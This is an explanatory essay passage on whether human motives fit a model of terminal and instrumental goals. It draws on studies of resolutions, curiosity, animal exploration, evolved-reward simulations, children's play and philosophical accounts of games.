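New Year's resolutions are a good test of how the two kinds of motive combine, because people usually make them for the sake of some later benefit. Woolley, Giurge and Fishbach (2025), in *Adherence to Personal Resolutions Across Time, Culture, and Goal Domains*, followed American adults for a year. At the start, 2,000 people rated their main resolution on a scale from 1 to 7, giving it an average of 6.27 for how useful and important it was and 5.41 for how enjoyable and engaging.

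At the next survey, about four months later, enjoyment predicted how well people thought they had kept the resolution, but importance did not. The same was true at the two later surveys, although the link with enjoyment was modest throughout and only 577 people answered all four. A smaller study in China, where 267 people reported back after a month, found the same pattern.

The researchers then counted the steps of 439 people who wanted to walk more. Those whose enjoyment was one standard deviation above average walked about 1,250 more steps a day than those with average enjoyment. Importance again made no significant difference. In an experiment, 763 people used an app that rates the health effects of food and cosmetics. Those who had read a description of it as a fun game scanned 11.6 products in a day on average, while those who had read a description of it as a useful source of information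 scanned 9.2. No group read a neutral description, so the first description may have encouraged scanning or the second may have discouraged it.

Woolley and colleagues also looked for the pattern seen at West Point and didn't find it. In their first three studies, enjoyment was no less helpful to people who thought their goal was important. People who considered a resolution important at one survey did not enjoy it less at the next. These results are more favourable to the separation claim than the cadet study is, but they don't test the effect of a reward, because nobody was paying the participants.

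Even so, importance made surprisingly little difference. Most people thought their resolutions were important, which left less variation to detect, but the result held when the researchers allowed for this. They suggest that delay matters, because people give less weight to benefits that are far off. In December, someone might count the health benefits of a run as 5. On a wet morning in February they might count them as 1, so that the run scores 3 + 1 − 4 = 0, and a slight difference in keenness would decide whether they went out. On this account, people still add up the values, but the weight they give a benefit depends on how far off it is. People do not seem to expect importance to matter so little. When the researchers asked what would help someone keep to a healthy diet, participants chose importance more often than enjoyment.

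### Frankfurt on the usefulness of final ends

If people who enjoy running are more likely to keep it up, wanting to run for its own sake is useful for their health. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a more general version of this point in *On the Usefulness of Final Ends* (1992). He argued that value passes from means to ends, in addition to passing from ends to means as the familiar view holds.

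In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005), Frankfurt imagines a person with no final ends, who wants each thing only for the sake of another. This person could be very busy but would never have a sense of genuine achievement. In *The Reasons of Love*, he adds that everything they did would be preparation for something else, and that they would tend to lose interest in it. People therefore need final ends to have something worth doing, which makes having them useful. Frankfurt also thinks that having something worth doing is valuable in itself. It follows that useful work has some value as an end precisely because it is useful.

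If he is right, the two terms in the running example are connected. Part of the 3 that the run is worth in itself may come from its health benefits. If a pill made the run useless for health, the runner might also find it less worthwhile in itself.

Moran (2007), in *Review Essay on The Reasons of Love*, doubts that Frankfurt's argument works as it stands. Being a parent or a musician is never finished, yet it need not seem empty. Frankfurt's two claims also conflict. If useful activity always has some value in itself, nobody could lead a life in which everything was merely a means, so the lack of final ends could not be what makes a life empty. Moran suspects that Frankfurt has in mind large commitments that shape a whole life. But people do many things for their own sake, such as playing tennis, without deep commitment, and Frankfurt would need a separate argument to show that a good life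 requires more than this.

Even if Frankfurt's argument succeeds, it needs an account of how someone can, without contradiction, want something for its own sake because doing so is useful. Schmidtz gives one by separating the reasons for choosing an end from the reasons for pursuing it. Someone may cultivate a love of writing partly because it could help them get a university job. They might still write for more than the job, and may well want to go on writing after they retire. Similarly, a person might be healthier if they ate broccoli for its taste.

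The model can accommodate Frankfurt's argument, with some added complexity, by giving one value to writing and another to being a person who loves writing. The second value is hard to calculate separately for each end because it depends on the person's other interests. A first absorbing interest might transform someone's life, while a tenth might only compete with the other nine for time. A utility function that scores whole lives can account for this, but one that adds up a fixed value for each end cannot.

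## Curiosity and basic psychological needs

The terminal-and-instrumental model does not specify which goals are terminal or how many there are, so a defender can add a new one whenever people want something that their known goals don't explain. In the 1930s and 1940s, the American psychologist Clark Hull developed a more restrictive theory. It had a short list of ultimate motives, all of them biological, and held that animals and people learn every other motive from these. This theory was much easier to test than the general model, and it failed when tested.

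### Hull's drive theory

Hull traced all behaviour to a few primary drives, such as hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain (Singh, Lewis and colleagues, 2010, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*). A drive starts with a bodily deficit. An animal short of water becomes thirsty, thirst makes it active, and drinking removes the deficit. The relief reinforces whatever the animal did just beforehand, so the animal is more likely to do it again next time.

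Other motives arise through secondary reinforcement. If a bell regularly rings before food arrives, the bell itself becomes rewarding. In the model's terms, the primary drives supply the terminal goals and the learned motives are instrumental, but Hull's animals acquire a learned motive by association and don't have to work out what leads to what. Psychologists applied the same reasoning to love. Harlow (1958) reports in *Nature of Love* that they commonly believed infants learn to love their mothers because mothers relieve hunger, thirst and pain.

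Experiments can test two predictions of this theory. Animals should have no interest in an activity that has never been paired with food, water or some other relief, and a learned motive should fade once it stops leading to any of these.

### Puzzles, windows and cloth mothers

In 1950 Harry Harlow, Margaret Kuenne Harlow and Donald Meyer gave rhesus monkeys a mechanical puzzle, and the monkeys learned to take it apart with no reward for solving it. *Stimulation Drives*, an encyclopedia article, describes a test in which monkeys faced a board of red and green screw eyes. Only the red ones came out easily, and a monkey that took hold of one could handle it for several seconds. Within a few sessions the monkeys reached for the red ones and seldom touched the green. They had learned to tell the colours apart, as they might have for food, but the only apparent reward was handling the screw eyes.

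Robert Butler found in 1953 that monkeys would also learn to distinguish colours when the reward was a brief look out of a closed box. Macmillan's *Brain Maintenance*, drawing on later work by Butler and Harlow, describes a toy train as a strong incentive for a monkey looking through the door, and a bowl of fruit as a weaker one. If looking were rewarding only because it had led to food in the past, one would expect the fruit to be the stronger incentive.

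Harlow then tested the usual account of love by raising infant monkeys with two artificial mothers, one made of bare wire and the other covered in cloth. Even infants fed by the wire mother spent most of their time clinging to the cloth one. Harlow also frightened the infants with a mechanical teddy bear that moved towards them beating a drum (*Love in Infant Monkeys*, 1959). They overwhelmingly went to the cloth mother for comfort, whichever mother had fed them, and this preference grew stronger with time. Hull's theory predicts the opposite trend for infants fed by the wire mother, because each feed again paired wire with relief from hunger.

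Singh and colleagues give two reasons to doubt a possible defense of Hull, that each animal explores because exploring led to food earlier in its life. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much opportunity to learn that connection. Learned rewards also lose their power unless experience keeps renewing the connection, whereas the opportunity to explore stays rewarding without renewal. Under some conditions, hungry rats will explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, or cross an electrified grid to reach one.

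Caged monkeys may be unusually eager for something to do, so these experiments are a poor guide to how strong such motives are in ordinary human life. They are still a serious problem for Hull's theory, which he meant to cover animals as well as people.

Some psychologists tried to repair drive theory by adding a drive to explore and a drive to manipulate objects. Robert White objected in 1959 that these did not work like drives. Exploring doesn't make up for a bodily deficit, and no single act completes it the way a meal satisfies hunger. White proposed instead that people and animals have a competence motive. They enjoy affecting their surroundings, and in the process they learn how to deal with them. Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci (2019) find a similar idea in Robert Woodworth's 1918 writing about the "pleasure of being a cause". On this view, a child is active to begin with, and hunger or thirst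 often interrupts what the child is doing.

### Telling curiosity apart from usefulness

Curiosity is difficult to isolate in people because information is so often useful. Decision theory can explain much of the demand for information without a terminal goal of knowing things. Suppose a diner can go to a familiar restaurant, worth 6, or to a new one that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0. With no further information, the new restaurant has an expected worth of 5, so the diner chooses the familiar one and gets 6. A reliable review would let the diner go to the new restaurant only if it is good:

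Expected worth with the review = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

The review is therefore worth 2. If the diner has already booked the new restaurant and can't cancel, the review is worth nothing, because it can't change where they eat. A diner who reads it anyway must have another reason.

Researchers apply the same idea by offering people information they cannot act on. *Curiosity or savouring?* calls the desire for such information non-instrumental curiosity. According to *Counterfactual curiosity in real decisions*, people have paid, exerted physical effort and even endured pain to learn a lottery's result straight away, although knowing it could not affect what they won.

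### Risking shocks for answers

*The Pandora Effect* (Hsee and Ruan, 2016) tested whether people would look for answers they expected to be unpleasant. The researchers showed 54 students electric-shock pens, supposedly left over from another experiment, and told them they could click the pens to pass the time. Some students saw five pens with red stickers, which gave shocks, and five with green stickers, which did not. Others saw ten pens with yellow stickers and knew only that some contained batteries. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Curiosity Leads Us to Seek Out Unpleasant, Even Painful, Outcomes*, students with the yellow pens clicked about five of them on average. Students who knew what each pen would do clicked about three, one green and two red.

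In another of their studies, participants had 48 buttons that each played the sound of either running water or nails on a chalkboard. They clicked about 39 when most buttons were labeled with a question mark and about 28 when most labels identified the sound. Those who clicked more felt worse afterwards.

Boredom probably explains some of the clicking, since the students had little else to do. Students even clicked red pens, which they knew would shock them, perhaps because they wondered how it felt. In *Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure*, people could give themselves four types of shock, including one of random strength. They showed no clear preference, and a large majority tried all four. Many said they were curious, for instance about how two shocks differed, and some may have been testing their limits. But boredom and a general interest in shocks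 would have affected both groups of students with pens, so neither explains why uncertainty led to more clicking.

Another result fits poorly with the expected utility formula. People could click on obscured pictures to reveal unpleasant insects, and those who first had to predict how they would feel about their choice clicked on fewer pictures and felt happier. If people were already weighing the outcomes of each choice, asking them to predict their feelings should have made little difference. Hsee and Ruan write that curious people "do not always perform consequentialist cost-benefit analyses".

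Lau, Ozono and colleagues (2020) compared curiosity with hunger in *Shared striatal activity in decisions to satisfy curiosity and hunger*. In their first experiment, 32 people who had not eaten for at least two hours watched videos of magic tricks and looked at pictures of food. They rated how curious they were about each trick, or how much they wanted each food, on a scale from 1 to 7. A wheel of fortune then showed them their chance of losing a gamble, which ranged from one in six to five in six, and they could gamble or refuse. Winning raised their chance of learning the secret or getting the food afterwards, while losing raised their chance of receiving more electric shock.

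People gambled less often as the risk of losing rose, and more often when they were more curious or wanted the food more. Their ratings of curiosity and of desire for food predicted gambling about equally well. In a second experiment with 29 people, the researchers found no evidence that curiosity distorted people's estimates of the odds. They then tested 61 people in a brain scanner, using magic tricks for some and trivia questions for others. Curiosity again predicted gambling, though less strongly than the desire for food did. For both kinds of reward, the striatum, a part of the brain involved in processing rewards, was more active when people accepted a gamble than when they refused one.

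The researchers never delivered any shocks, but participants wore electrodes throughout. In the later experiments, 89% rated their expectation of a shock at least 3 out of 5.

These results are strong evidence that people's ultimate motives go beyond bodily needs. They also give some support to the model's claim of a common ranking, because participants accepted a risk of pain for an answer much as they did for a snack. The experiment did not test whether each person's trade-offs were consistent with one another, as a utility function requires.

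### What curious people want

Someone who wants useless information may still want it for the sake of something else. In *Diverse motives for human curiosity*, Kobayashi, Ravaioli and colleagues (2019) separated the wish to reduce uncertainty from the wish to enjoy good news. The 257 participants saw two lotteries on each trial and knew that their payoff would be the sum of one prize from each. They could choose one of the two prizes to see in advance, but this choice did not affect the payoff.

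Suppose the first lottery pays between 120 and 280 points and the second between 230 and 310. Seeing the first prize leaves an 80-point range for the total, and seeing the second leaves a 160-point range. A person who wants to know how much they will receive should therefore look at the first prize, but one who wants something pleasant to look forward to should look at the second, because its average is higher.

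About half of the participants (49%) responded to both uncertainty and value, tending to choose prizes that were more uncertain and prizes that were more valuable. Another 17% responded only to uncertainty, preferring the less certain prize, 18% responded only to value, preferring the larger one, and 5% responded to neither. In a version with losses, 140 people tended to look at the smaller loss, as if to avoid dwelling on the larger one, but this effect was weaker and depended more on the context.

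Kobayashi and colleagues propose that people are interested in valuable prizes because they savour a reward much more once they are certain of it. If so, part of what looks like curiosity is instrumental, because the person wants the information to have a pleasant feeling. The preference for the more uncertain prize needs a different explanation.

In 1994, the economist George Loewenstein proposed an information-gap account of curiosity, in which people become curious when they notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know. This explains why curiosity is selective. Everyone is ignorant of countless things but notices only a few of these gaps. Someone who has never wondered about card tricks can see one and, a minute later, badly want to know how it works.

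Loewenstein thought that when people notice a gap in their knowledge, they feel deprived of something. This suggests that the terminal goal might be relief from that feeling, with the answer only a means to it. Curiosity would then resemble one of Hull's drives, except that it would start with missing knowledge instead of a bodily deficit. But people seek out riddles and detective stories, which someone who only wanted to be free of curiosity would avoid. Loewenstein replied that people expect the pleasure of finding out to make up for the discomfort. Lau and colleagues note that there is little direct evidence that curiosity is unpleasant. They compare it to a craving for food, which can be a powerful motive whether or not it feels bad.

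Another weakness of the relief explanation is that, if people wanted only relief, a pill that made them forget the question would be as good as the answer. Most people who had just seen an astonishing trick would probably rather learn the secret than take the pill.

Some researchers doubt that the information in these experiments is really useless. *An energizing role for motivation in information-seeking*, a study from the early COVID-19 pandemic, concludes that people generally seek useful information even in situations where researchers had attributed their behavior to non-instrumental curiosity. A trivia answer, for example, might be useful in a later conversation. *Counterfactual curiosity* notes that learning how a rejected option would have turned out can improve later decisions. This might help explain why people seek such information even though it can make them feel regret, as Lau,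 Sakaki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Role of the striatum in counterfactual information seeking*. The objection is fair for experiments with trivia and magic tricks, but much weaker for Kobayashi and colleagues' lotteries, where participants already knew the range of possible prizes and a computer drew each prize at random.

### Self-determination theory

Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who also studied the effect of rewards on interest, included White's idea of competence in a broader account called self-determination theory. They proposed that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy, which means acting willingly and agreeing with what they are doing; competence, the experience of dealing effectively with their surroundings; and relatedness, close and caring connections with others.

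The theory has strict criteria for a basic need. The need must be innate, common to people in all cultures and distinct from the other needs. Above all, it must be essential to well-being, so that people do better when they satisfy it and worse when something frustrates it. A desire for fame would not qualify if becoming famous left people no better off, however much they had wanted it.

In 2015 Beiwen Chen and colleagues tested whether these needs are universal, using questionnaires from 1,051 people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. They measured satisfaction and frustration separately, since having few close friends is different from having friends who are cold and dismissive. Satisfaction of each need predicted well-being even after the researchers allowed for the other two, and frustration of each need predicted ill-being. These relationships were similar in all four countries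 and did not depend on how strongly people said they wanted the need met.

The study relied on people's own reports and did not change how well anyone's needs were met, so it cannot show what caused what. Happy people might rate their friendships and abilities more favorably. The participants' average age was about 20, so the results may not apply to older people.

Critics have argued that autonomy matters more in Western cultures. In a 1999 study by Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, Anglo American children were most motivated when they chose a task themselves, while Asian American children were most motivated when they believed their mothers had chosen it for them. Deci and Ryan distinguish autonomy from independence, so a child who willingly accepts a mother's choice can still be acting autonomously. This distinction answers the objection but makes the claim harder to test, because almost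 any choice that someone accepts could count as autonomous.

Another criticism is that the list of three needs is somewhat arbitrary. In 2001, Kennon Sheldon and colleagues compared ten candidate needs by asking students about their most satisfying experiences. All three of Deci and Ryan's needs ranked near the top, but so did self-esteem. A defender can reply that self-esteem comes from satisfying the other needs, though this would require separate evidence.

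Even if the list is correct, needs in this sense are different from terminal goals, because a person can need something without wanting it. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that autonomy is good even for people with little desire for it, but that doesn't show that autonomy is one of their terminal goals. Needing and wanting are probably connected, since Sheldon and Alexander Gunz found in 2009 that people who felt short of one of these experiences tended to want more of it. But someone can be lonely for years and look for wealth or status instead of company.

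### Do these motives really serve survival?

Curiosity, competence and affection all help animals survive and reproduce, so one might conclude that they are instrumental and that survival or reproduction is the terminal goal.

Psychologists who reject Hull's theory generally accept that these motives are useful. Singh and colleagues point out that suitably cautious exploration helps animals find food and escape danger. *Metacognition of curiosity* suggests that people may have acquired a desire for apparently useless information because information is useful in general. However, the reason a species has a motive is separate from what an individual with that motive wants. For example, a toddler who bangs on a saucepan is not trying to improve their chances of reproducing.

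If the dependence claim is right, people who wanted sex only as a means of reproducing would lose interest in it when using contraception. Likewise, people who wanted answers only to improve their chances of survival would lose interest in a magic trick on realising that its secret had no practical use. People do neither, so they don't want sex only in order to reproduce, or answers only in order to survive.

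The argument from survival would make eating instrumental too, because animals that ate when they were short of energy left more descendants. Reproduction would then be the only terminal goal, and very few people treat it as their only aim.

### Simulations of evolved reward

Computer simulations can show how selection for one thing produces agents that want another. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) distinguished between an agent's fitness and its reward. Fitness stood for reproductive success and depended only on how much food the agent ate during its life. Reward was the signal the agent learned from. They tried thousands of ways of assigning reward and measured how much food agents ate, on average, when learning from each.

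In one simulation, an agent moved around a grid with boxes in two of its four corners. To eat, it had to open a closed box and take the food on the next step, before the food escaped. The boxes' locations varied from one life to another. In the harder version, the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000 of the agent's 20,000 steps.

The best of 54,000 reward functions for the harder version rewarded eating and also encouraged opening boxes. A hungry agent received a reward of −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. The agent therefore opened boxes during the first half of its life, although this gave it no food, and was ready to eat as soon as food appeared. An agent rewarded only for eating had to learn at that point that opening boxes led to food.

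The simulation in the 2010 paper gave a larger difference. A simulated bird looked for worms in three dead-end corridors. It could not see a worm until it reached it, and each time it ate one, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The researchers considered rewards of this form:

Reward = a × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. If the bird repeats an action immediately, c is 1 and the second term is 0. If it last did so ten steps ago, the second term is 0.9 × b. The second term therefore rewards the bird for doing something it has not done recently.

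| What the reward depended on | a | b | Average number of worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so the bird moved at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating and novelty, with the best weights found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird rewarded only for eating did worse than one that moved at random. It planned its route with a faulty model of the world, in which worms reappeared where it had found them before, and it usually got stuck. The reward for novelty kept the bird searching.

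For these agents, exploration is a terminal goal in the model's sense, because it is part of their reward and not something they learned to value as a way to get food. Singh and colleagues explain that such rewards make up for an agent's limitations. An agent with unlimited time, in a stable and fully visible environment, could do just as well with a reward for food alone. They conclude that intrinsic and extrinsic rewards differ only in how directly they relate to fitness, since even eating and sex are just predictors of reproductive success.

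The simulations show that selection can favour a built-in reward for exploring, but they cannot show that this happened in human evolution. The researchers had also decided in advance that a reward could depend on novelty or on the state of the boxes. It is unclear what in a person would correspond to a reward function, if anything does. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) addresses this question.

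### Adding terminal goals

The failure of Hull's theory doesn't refute the general model, because the model doesn't require terminal goals to be few or biological. A defender can add learning, having effects on the world and being close to other people as terminal goals. The simulated bird, which has a terminal goal of exploring alongside its goal of eating, fits the model.

But each added terminal goal makes the model less informative. Hull's theory ruled out a monkey working just to see a toy train, whereas a theory that adds a terminal goal for every new motive rules out very little. To avoid this, a defender of the model needs independent evidence that a motive is terminal, such as evidence that it appears early in life, continues without outside reward and leads people to give up other things they want. The evidence for curiosity is fairly good on all three counts.

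The new terminal goal is harder to specify. *The Curious U*, a 2025 review of theories of curiosity, notes that people seek information for several reasons, which can compete with learning as much as possible. Kobayashi and colleagues' participants differed from one another in this way. A person who wanted to know as much as possible would also behave differently from one who wanted to answer whichever question had just caught their attention. The second description fits people better, but it refers to a series of short-lived wants, each of which begins with a question and ends with its answer.

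### Needs that people can satisfy

People stop eating when they are full, and they can have enough company for one evening. This is consistent with a model in which agents maximise utility, because utility does not have to increase with the amount of each good. Suppose the first hour with friends is worth 3 to someone, the second 2, the third 0 and the fourth −1. This person gets the highest total by leaving after two or three hours.

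Another simulation in the 2009 paper shows why a moderate desire can be best. Agents gained fitness only by eating, but they could not eat while thirsty, and water was in a different corner from food. The best reward functions penalized thirst slightly, and fitness peaked when thirst lowered a hungry agent's reward by 0.04. Agents with no such penalty ate less over their lives. Agents with a much larger penalty also ate less, because they drank so often that they had too little time to eat.

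The balance between needs seems to matter for people as well. Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec reported in 2006 that people who satisfied their three psychological needs about equally had higher well-being than people with the same total but a less even spread. Scores of 5, 5 and 5 add up to 15, as do scores of 7, 7 and 1, but the first person would tend to be better off. A utility function can represent this if each further gain in a need counts for less than the one before. With square roots, for example, the totals are:

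√5 + √5 + √5 ≈ 6.7

√7 + √7 + √1 ≈ 6.3

The mathematics can therefore represent needs that people can satisfy, but whether people still act as maximisers after satisfying them is less clear. Someone who maximised the expected satisfaction of a need would still have a reason to make that satisfaction more certain and longer lasting. People do this to some extent, for example by saving money or getting married, but they also often decide that they have enough and turn to something else.

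## Play and games

According to the outcomes claim, a terminal goal is a result that a person wants however it comes about. The keen gardener who refuses free help does not quite fit this claim. Play fits it even less well, because people at play often make a result harder to get and have little use for it afterwards.

### How play differs from practical action

Gordon Burghardt, who studies animal behaviour, wanted a definition of play that would work for any species. He had decided that reptiles play after seeing a Nile softshell turtle bat a basketball around at the National Zoo in Washington. His definition has five criteria, each describing a way play differs from practical action.

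1. Play is not fully functional at the time. A cat that catches a mouse gets a meal, but a kitten that catches a piece of string does not.
2. Play is voluntary, pleasurable or done for its own sake. People do many practical things only because they have to.
3. Play differs in form or timing from the serious behaviour it resembles. Puppies in a play fight hold back their bites, and they fight like this long before they have anything to fight over.
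4. Players repeat what they do, but not rigidly. A practical action usually stops once it has worked.
5. Players are relaxed, which generally means fed, healthy and safe. Practical action is often a response to hunger or danger.

*Defining and Recognizing Play* counts a behaviour as play only if it meets each of the paper's criteria in at least one respect. Play can still be useful, for example by building strength for later. The criteria also don't specify what the player wants, so a kitten can be playing with a string even if it very much wants to catch it.

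### Children who choose the harder way

Chu and Schulz (2023), in *Not Playing by the Rules*, tested whether children become less efficient when they play. They first showed 24 children, aged three to six, three stories in which one character did something the short way and another did it the long way. In one story, the first character ran straight to a box to get a key, while the second hopped towards it in circles. Asked which character was playing, 14 children picked the inefficient one every time and nine did so in two stories out of three. The long way was also more eye-catching, which may have influenced their answers, so the researchers then observed what children did themselves.

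In the next experiment, 38 children each fetched something twice, once as a task and once as a game. One room had pencils in a cup on a low desk and more pencils on the wall, some so high that a child had to jump for them. The other room had a box of stickers in the middle of a spiral of coloured dots on the carpet. For the task, the experimenter said she needed a pencil or some stickers and asked the child to help. For the game, she suggested that the child go and play, perhaps by trying to get them.

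In the last experiments, children searched for a ball or a musical button. The ball was either in a drawer on its own or in one of twelve other drawers, and the button was on a toy with two buttons or a toy with eight. Starting with the smaller set makes sense, because a child who finds nothing there will soon know to look in the larger one. In the task, children needed the ball for a ramp or the music to make a puppet dance, while in the game they played hide-and-seek.

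| What children did | Who took part | Costly choice | Chose it in the task | Chose it in the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetched pencils or stickers | 38 aged four and five | Reaching for the wall, or not going straight to the stickers | 7 (18%) | 25 (66%) |
| Searched | 40 aged four and five | Starting with the larger set | 9 (23%) | 24 (60%) |
| Searched, in a repeat of the study | 40 aged four and five | Starting with the larger set | 10 (25%) | 30 (75%) |
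| Searched, in the same repeat | 29 aged three | Starting with the larger set | 17 (59%) | 22 (76%) |

The result was clearest with the stickers. All 19 children who were helping went straight to the box, but 12 of the 19 who were playing did not. With the pencils, seven of 19 reached for the wall even when they were helping, and the difference between helping and playing could have been due to chance.

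The playing children were not acting at random. All 13 who wanted a pencil from the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took the long way to the stickers kept to the spiral. Six went round it twice, and one child went round five times, at one point taking the stickers, putting them back and setting off again. A child who wanted only to have the stickers would have had no reason to put them back.

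Most four- and five-year-olds knew that the smaller set was easier to search, including 36 of the 54 who had just chosen the larger one for their game. The three-year-olds did not reliably know this, so we can infer less from their choices. But the search experiments are weaker evidence of needless effort than the sticker results, because the children were choosing which game to play, and hide-and-seek with only one drawer would barely work as a game.

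The experimenter also used the words "play" and "game", so the children may partly have been showing what they thought those words meant. Chu and Schulz doubt this explains the results. They also doubt that children simply like difficulty, since few would walk twice as far to the school bus for fun. Children may enjoy choosing the difficulty themselves.

Chu and Schulz conclude that children at play are efficient, but relative to a utility function they have made up. Suppose that the stickers are worth 2, walking straight to them costs 1 and following the spiral costs 3. A child who is helping scores 2 − 1 = 1 for the straight route and 2 − 3 = −1 for the spiral. For a child who is playing, arriving along the spiral might be worth 5 and arriving any other way might be worth nothing:

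Straight to the box = 0 − 1 = −1

Along the spiral = 5 − 3 = 2

Along the spiral, with some wandering = 5 − 4 = 1

The child still picks the option with the highest score. But all three routes end at the same box of stickers, so the 5 points must be for the route rather than the stickers.

### Goals as programs

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, studied invented goals of this kind in more detail. Participants explored a simulated child's bedroom online, and each made up a single-player game with a scoring system. The researchers translated 98 of these games into short computer programs, each of which scores a record of what a player did. In one game, the player must throw a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. A photograph of the room afterwards would not show whether the player had followed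 the rules.

The researchers also built a system that generated new games in the same programming language. A hundred people rated a selection. They found the new games about as human-like and fun as the participants' own when the games were broadly similar in type to ones participants had invented, but gave lower ratings to games of other types. This is some evidence that the programs capture how people build goals.

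A program that scores a whole course of action is a utility function over histories, and anyone can write such a function afterwards to fit any behavior, even a robot's twitching. Games avoid this problem because their inventors state the rules before anyone plays, and most of what a person could do in the room would score nothing under those rules. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) point out in later work that when a child explains a new game, others can immediately play it, judge how well they are doing and suggest variations.

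The model can therefore represent goals like these if terminal goals don't have to be end states. But the evidence covers only some goals. The researchers asked for games with scores, and they say it isn't obvious how to turn a goal like doing well at school into a program.

A scoring program also does not explain why anyone would want the points. People often pursue goals that bring them neither practical benefits nor information, so curiosity is not a full explanation. *In praise of folly* (Chu, Tenenbaum and Schulz, 2024) suggests that such goals help people think. Davidson and colleagues mention a man who set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. Someone with that goal has to keep track of the remaining spaces and work out when each is likely to be free. Even a foolish goal gives people something to test their ideas against, and others may find the ideas useful without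 sharing the goal.

The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Play* describes this explanation as speculative. Even if the explanation is right, players need not be trying to become better thinkers, just as a toddler who explores is not trying to survive.

### Bernard Suits and the unwanted helicopter

In 1978 the philosopher Bernard Suits explained why people playing games refuse short cuts. A game has a goal, such as getting a ball into a hole, and rules that forbid the most efficient ways of achieving it. The players accept these rules because they want to do the activity the rules make possible. Suits summarized playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". Nguyen (2019), in *Games and the Art of Agency*, applies this to a marathon. Runners don't usually care about being at the finish line as such, or they would take a taxi.

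Suits contrasted games with what he called technical activity, in which people use efficient means to get something worth having however they get it. For example, suppose an engineer has to repair a radio mast on top of a cliff. If the repair is worth 10 and the effort of climbing takes away 4, climbing scores 6 and a free helicopter ride scores 10, so the engineer takes the helicopter.

A climber who climbs for sport turns down a helicopter ride to the top. She aims for the top because of what she gets from trying to reach it, and this reason would be just as good if she failed. Being at the top is not her terminal goal, since the helicopter would get her there. It is not an ordinary instrumental goal either, because she doesn't expect it to lead to anything else she wants, and reaching it ends the climb.

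The top matters to the climber only as the goal of a climb she is making, so it is hard to give it a value of its own. If the top is worth 0 to her and the climb is worth 5, she should be almost as happy to stop a metre below the top, but most climbers would be annoyed. If the top is worth 2 in itself, she should accept a helicopter ride there on a day when she is too tired to climb, but she may see no point in that.

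Suits meant his analysis to cover all games. Critics have objected that some role-playing games have no obstacles, and Nguyen agrees. He treats the analysis as an account of one kind of play that doesn't include a child pretending to be a dragon.

### Striving play

Achievement players, as Nguyen calls them, want the result, whether they play poker for money or just love winning. They fit the terminal-and-instrumental model easily. A striving player takes up the goal of winning in order to have the struggle. The struggle may itself be a means to something else, as for someone who runs marathons to stay healthy. A person can be both kinds of player at once, enjoying a poker game while hoping to make money from it.

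Nguyen argues from his own experience that striving play exists. He took up racquetball with his wife for health and enjoyment. He imagines that the two of them are evenly matched and that a professional offers free lessons to him alone. Someone who wanted to win as often as possible would accept. Nguyen tries wholeheartedly to win whenever he is on court, but he thinks it would be reasonable to refuse, because the lessons would make the matches one-sided.

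His other argument concerns what he calls stupid games. In Twister, players try to keep their balance in awkward positions, and the funniest part is when everyone falls over. Falling on purpose would spoil the joke, so players have to try to stay up even though that isn't why they play.

### Is the experience of playing the real goal?

A defender of the model can reply that striving players have an ordinary terminal goal, the experience of playing, and that trying to win is a means to it. This explains why the climber refuses the helicopter, which would leave out the climb, and why Nguyen refuses the lessons, which would spoil his matches. It also explains why players can lose interest in winning once the game is over. Trying to win has then served its purpose, so the dependence claim predicts that they will stop trying.

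The reply works less well for choices made during the game. Suppose a chess player enjoying a game sees a move that would win at once. Another half-hour of play would be worth 3 to her, and the win itself is worth 0. If she wanted to win only for the sake of the experience, she should avoid the winning move. Nguyen observes that holding back like this would be odd in the middle of a game, although refusing lessons beforehand is not. Ordinary means are different, since someone who drives to a shop mainly for the pleasure of driving can take the long way round without spoiling the drive.

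The defender can answer that a player who held back would no longer be absorbed in the game and so would lose the experience anyway. Camp explains in *Agency, Stability, and Permeability in “Games”* (2023) that Nguyen calls such goals self-effacing, meaning that people cannot achieve them by aiming at them directly. To get the experience, players have to put it out of their minds and care about winning.

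This explains well why players must care, but it changes the model. While the game lasts, winning guides the player's choices much as a terminal goal would, and the goal of having a good experience does not guide individual moves. Nguyen calls winning a disposable end, meaning one that a player adopts voluntarily, wants for its own sake for a while, and can drop without harm to their lasting values. Taken strictly, the fixity claim does not allow for terminal goals that last only as long as a game.

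A disposable end, such as winning a game, is also not just a shortcut like an outdated stored value. People generally override outdated stored values when they have time to think, but a chess player with half an hour to think still spends it working out how to win.

People can also become attached to goals quickly outside games. Chu (2023), in *Goals, Play, and Cognitive Pragmatism*, found that adults and children stuck with a goal they had chosen even when a less demanding one was available. Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, in *The adaptive value of stubborn goals*, suggest that this attachment protects a goal from interference and keeps people going when there is no immediate reward. It may let a player care about something as arbitrary as getting a ball through a hoop. But attachment would not explain why players stop caring when the game ends, and the appeal to experience explains this better.

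### Do players only pretend to want to win?

The model could also keep its fixed terminal goals if striving players were only pretending to want to win. Camp sets out the case for this view. A theatregoer's heart may race during a frightening scene, but he doesn't run for the exit, so he isn't really afraid. Similarly, a player who turns down free lessons doesn't really want to win. Nguyen objects that people who were pretending would concentrate on looking as if they cared, whereas players concentrate on winning. Camp doubts that this settles the question, because both sides agree on what players feel and do during the game and differ over how to describe it.

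Camp prefers to say that players really do want to win for a time. But she thinks both sides exaggerate how well people separate a game from the rest of their lives. Players often stay aware of how others are feeling, and this affects their moves. A parent may pass up a winning move to keep a child in the game, which suggests a player's larger goals sometimes guide individual moves.

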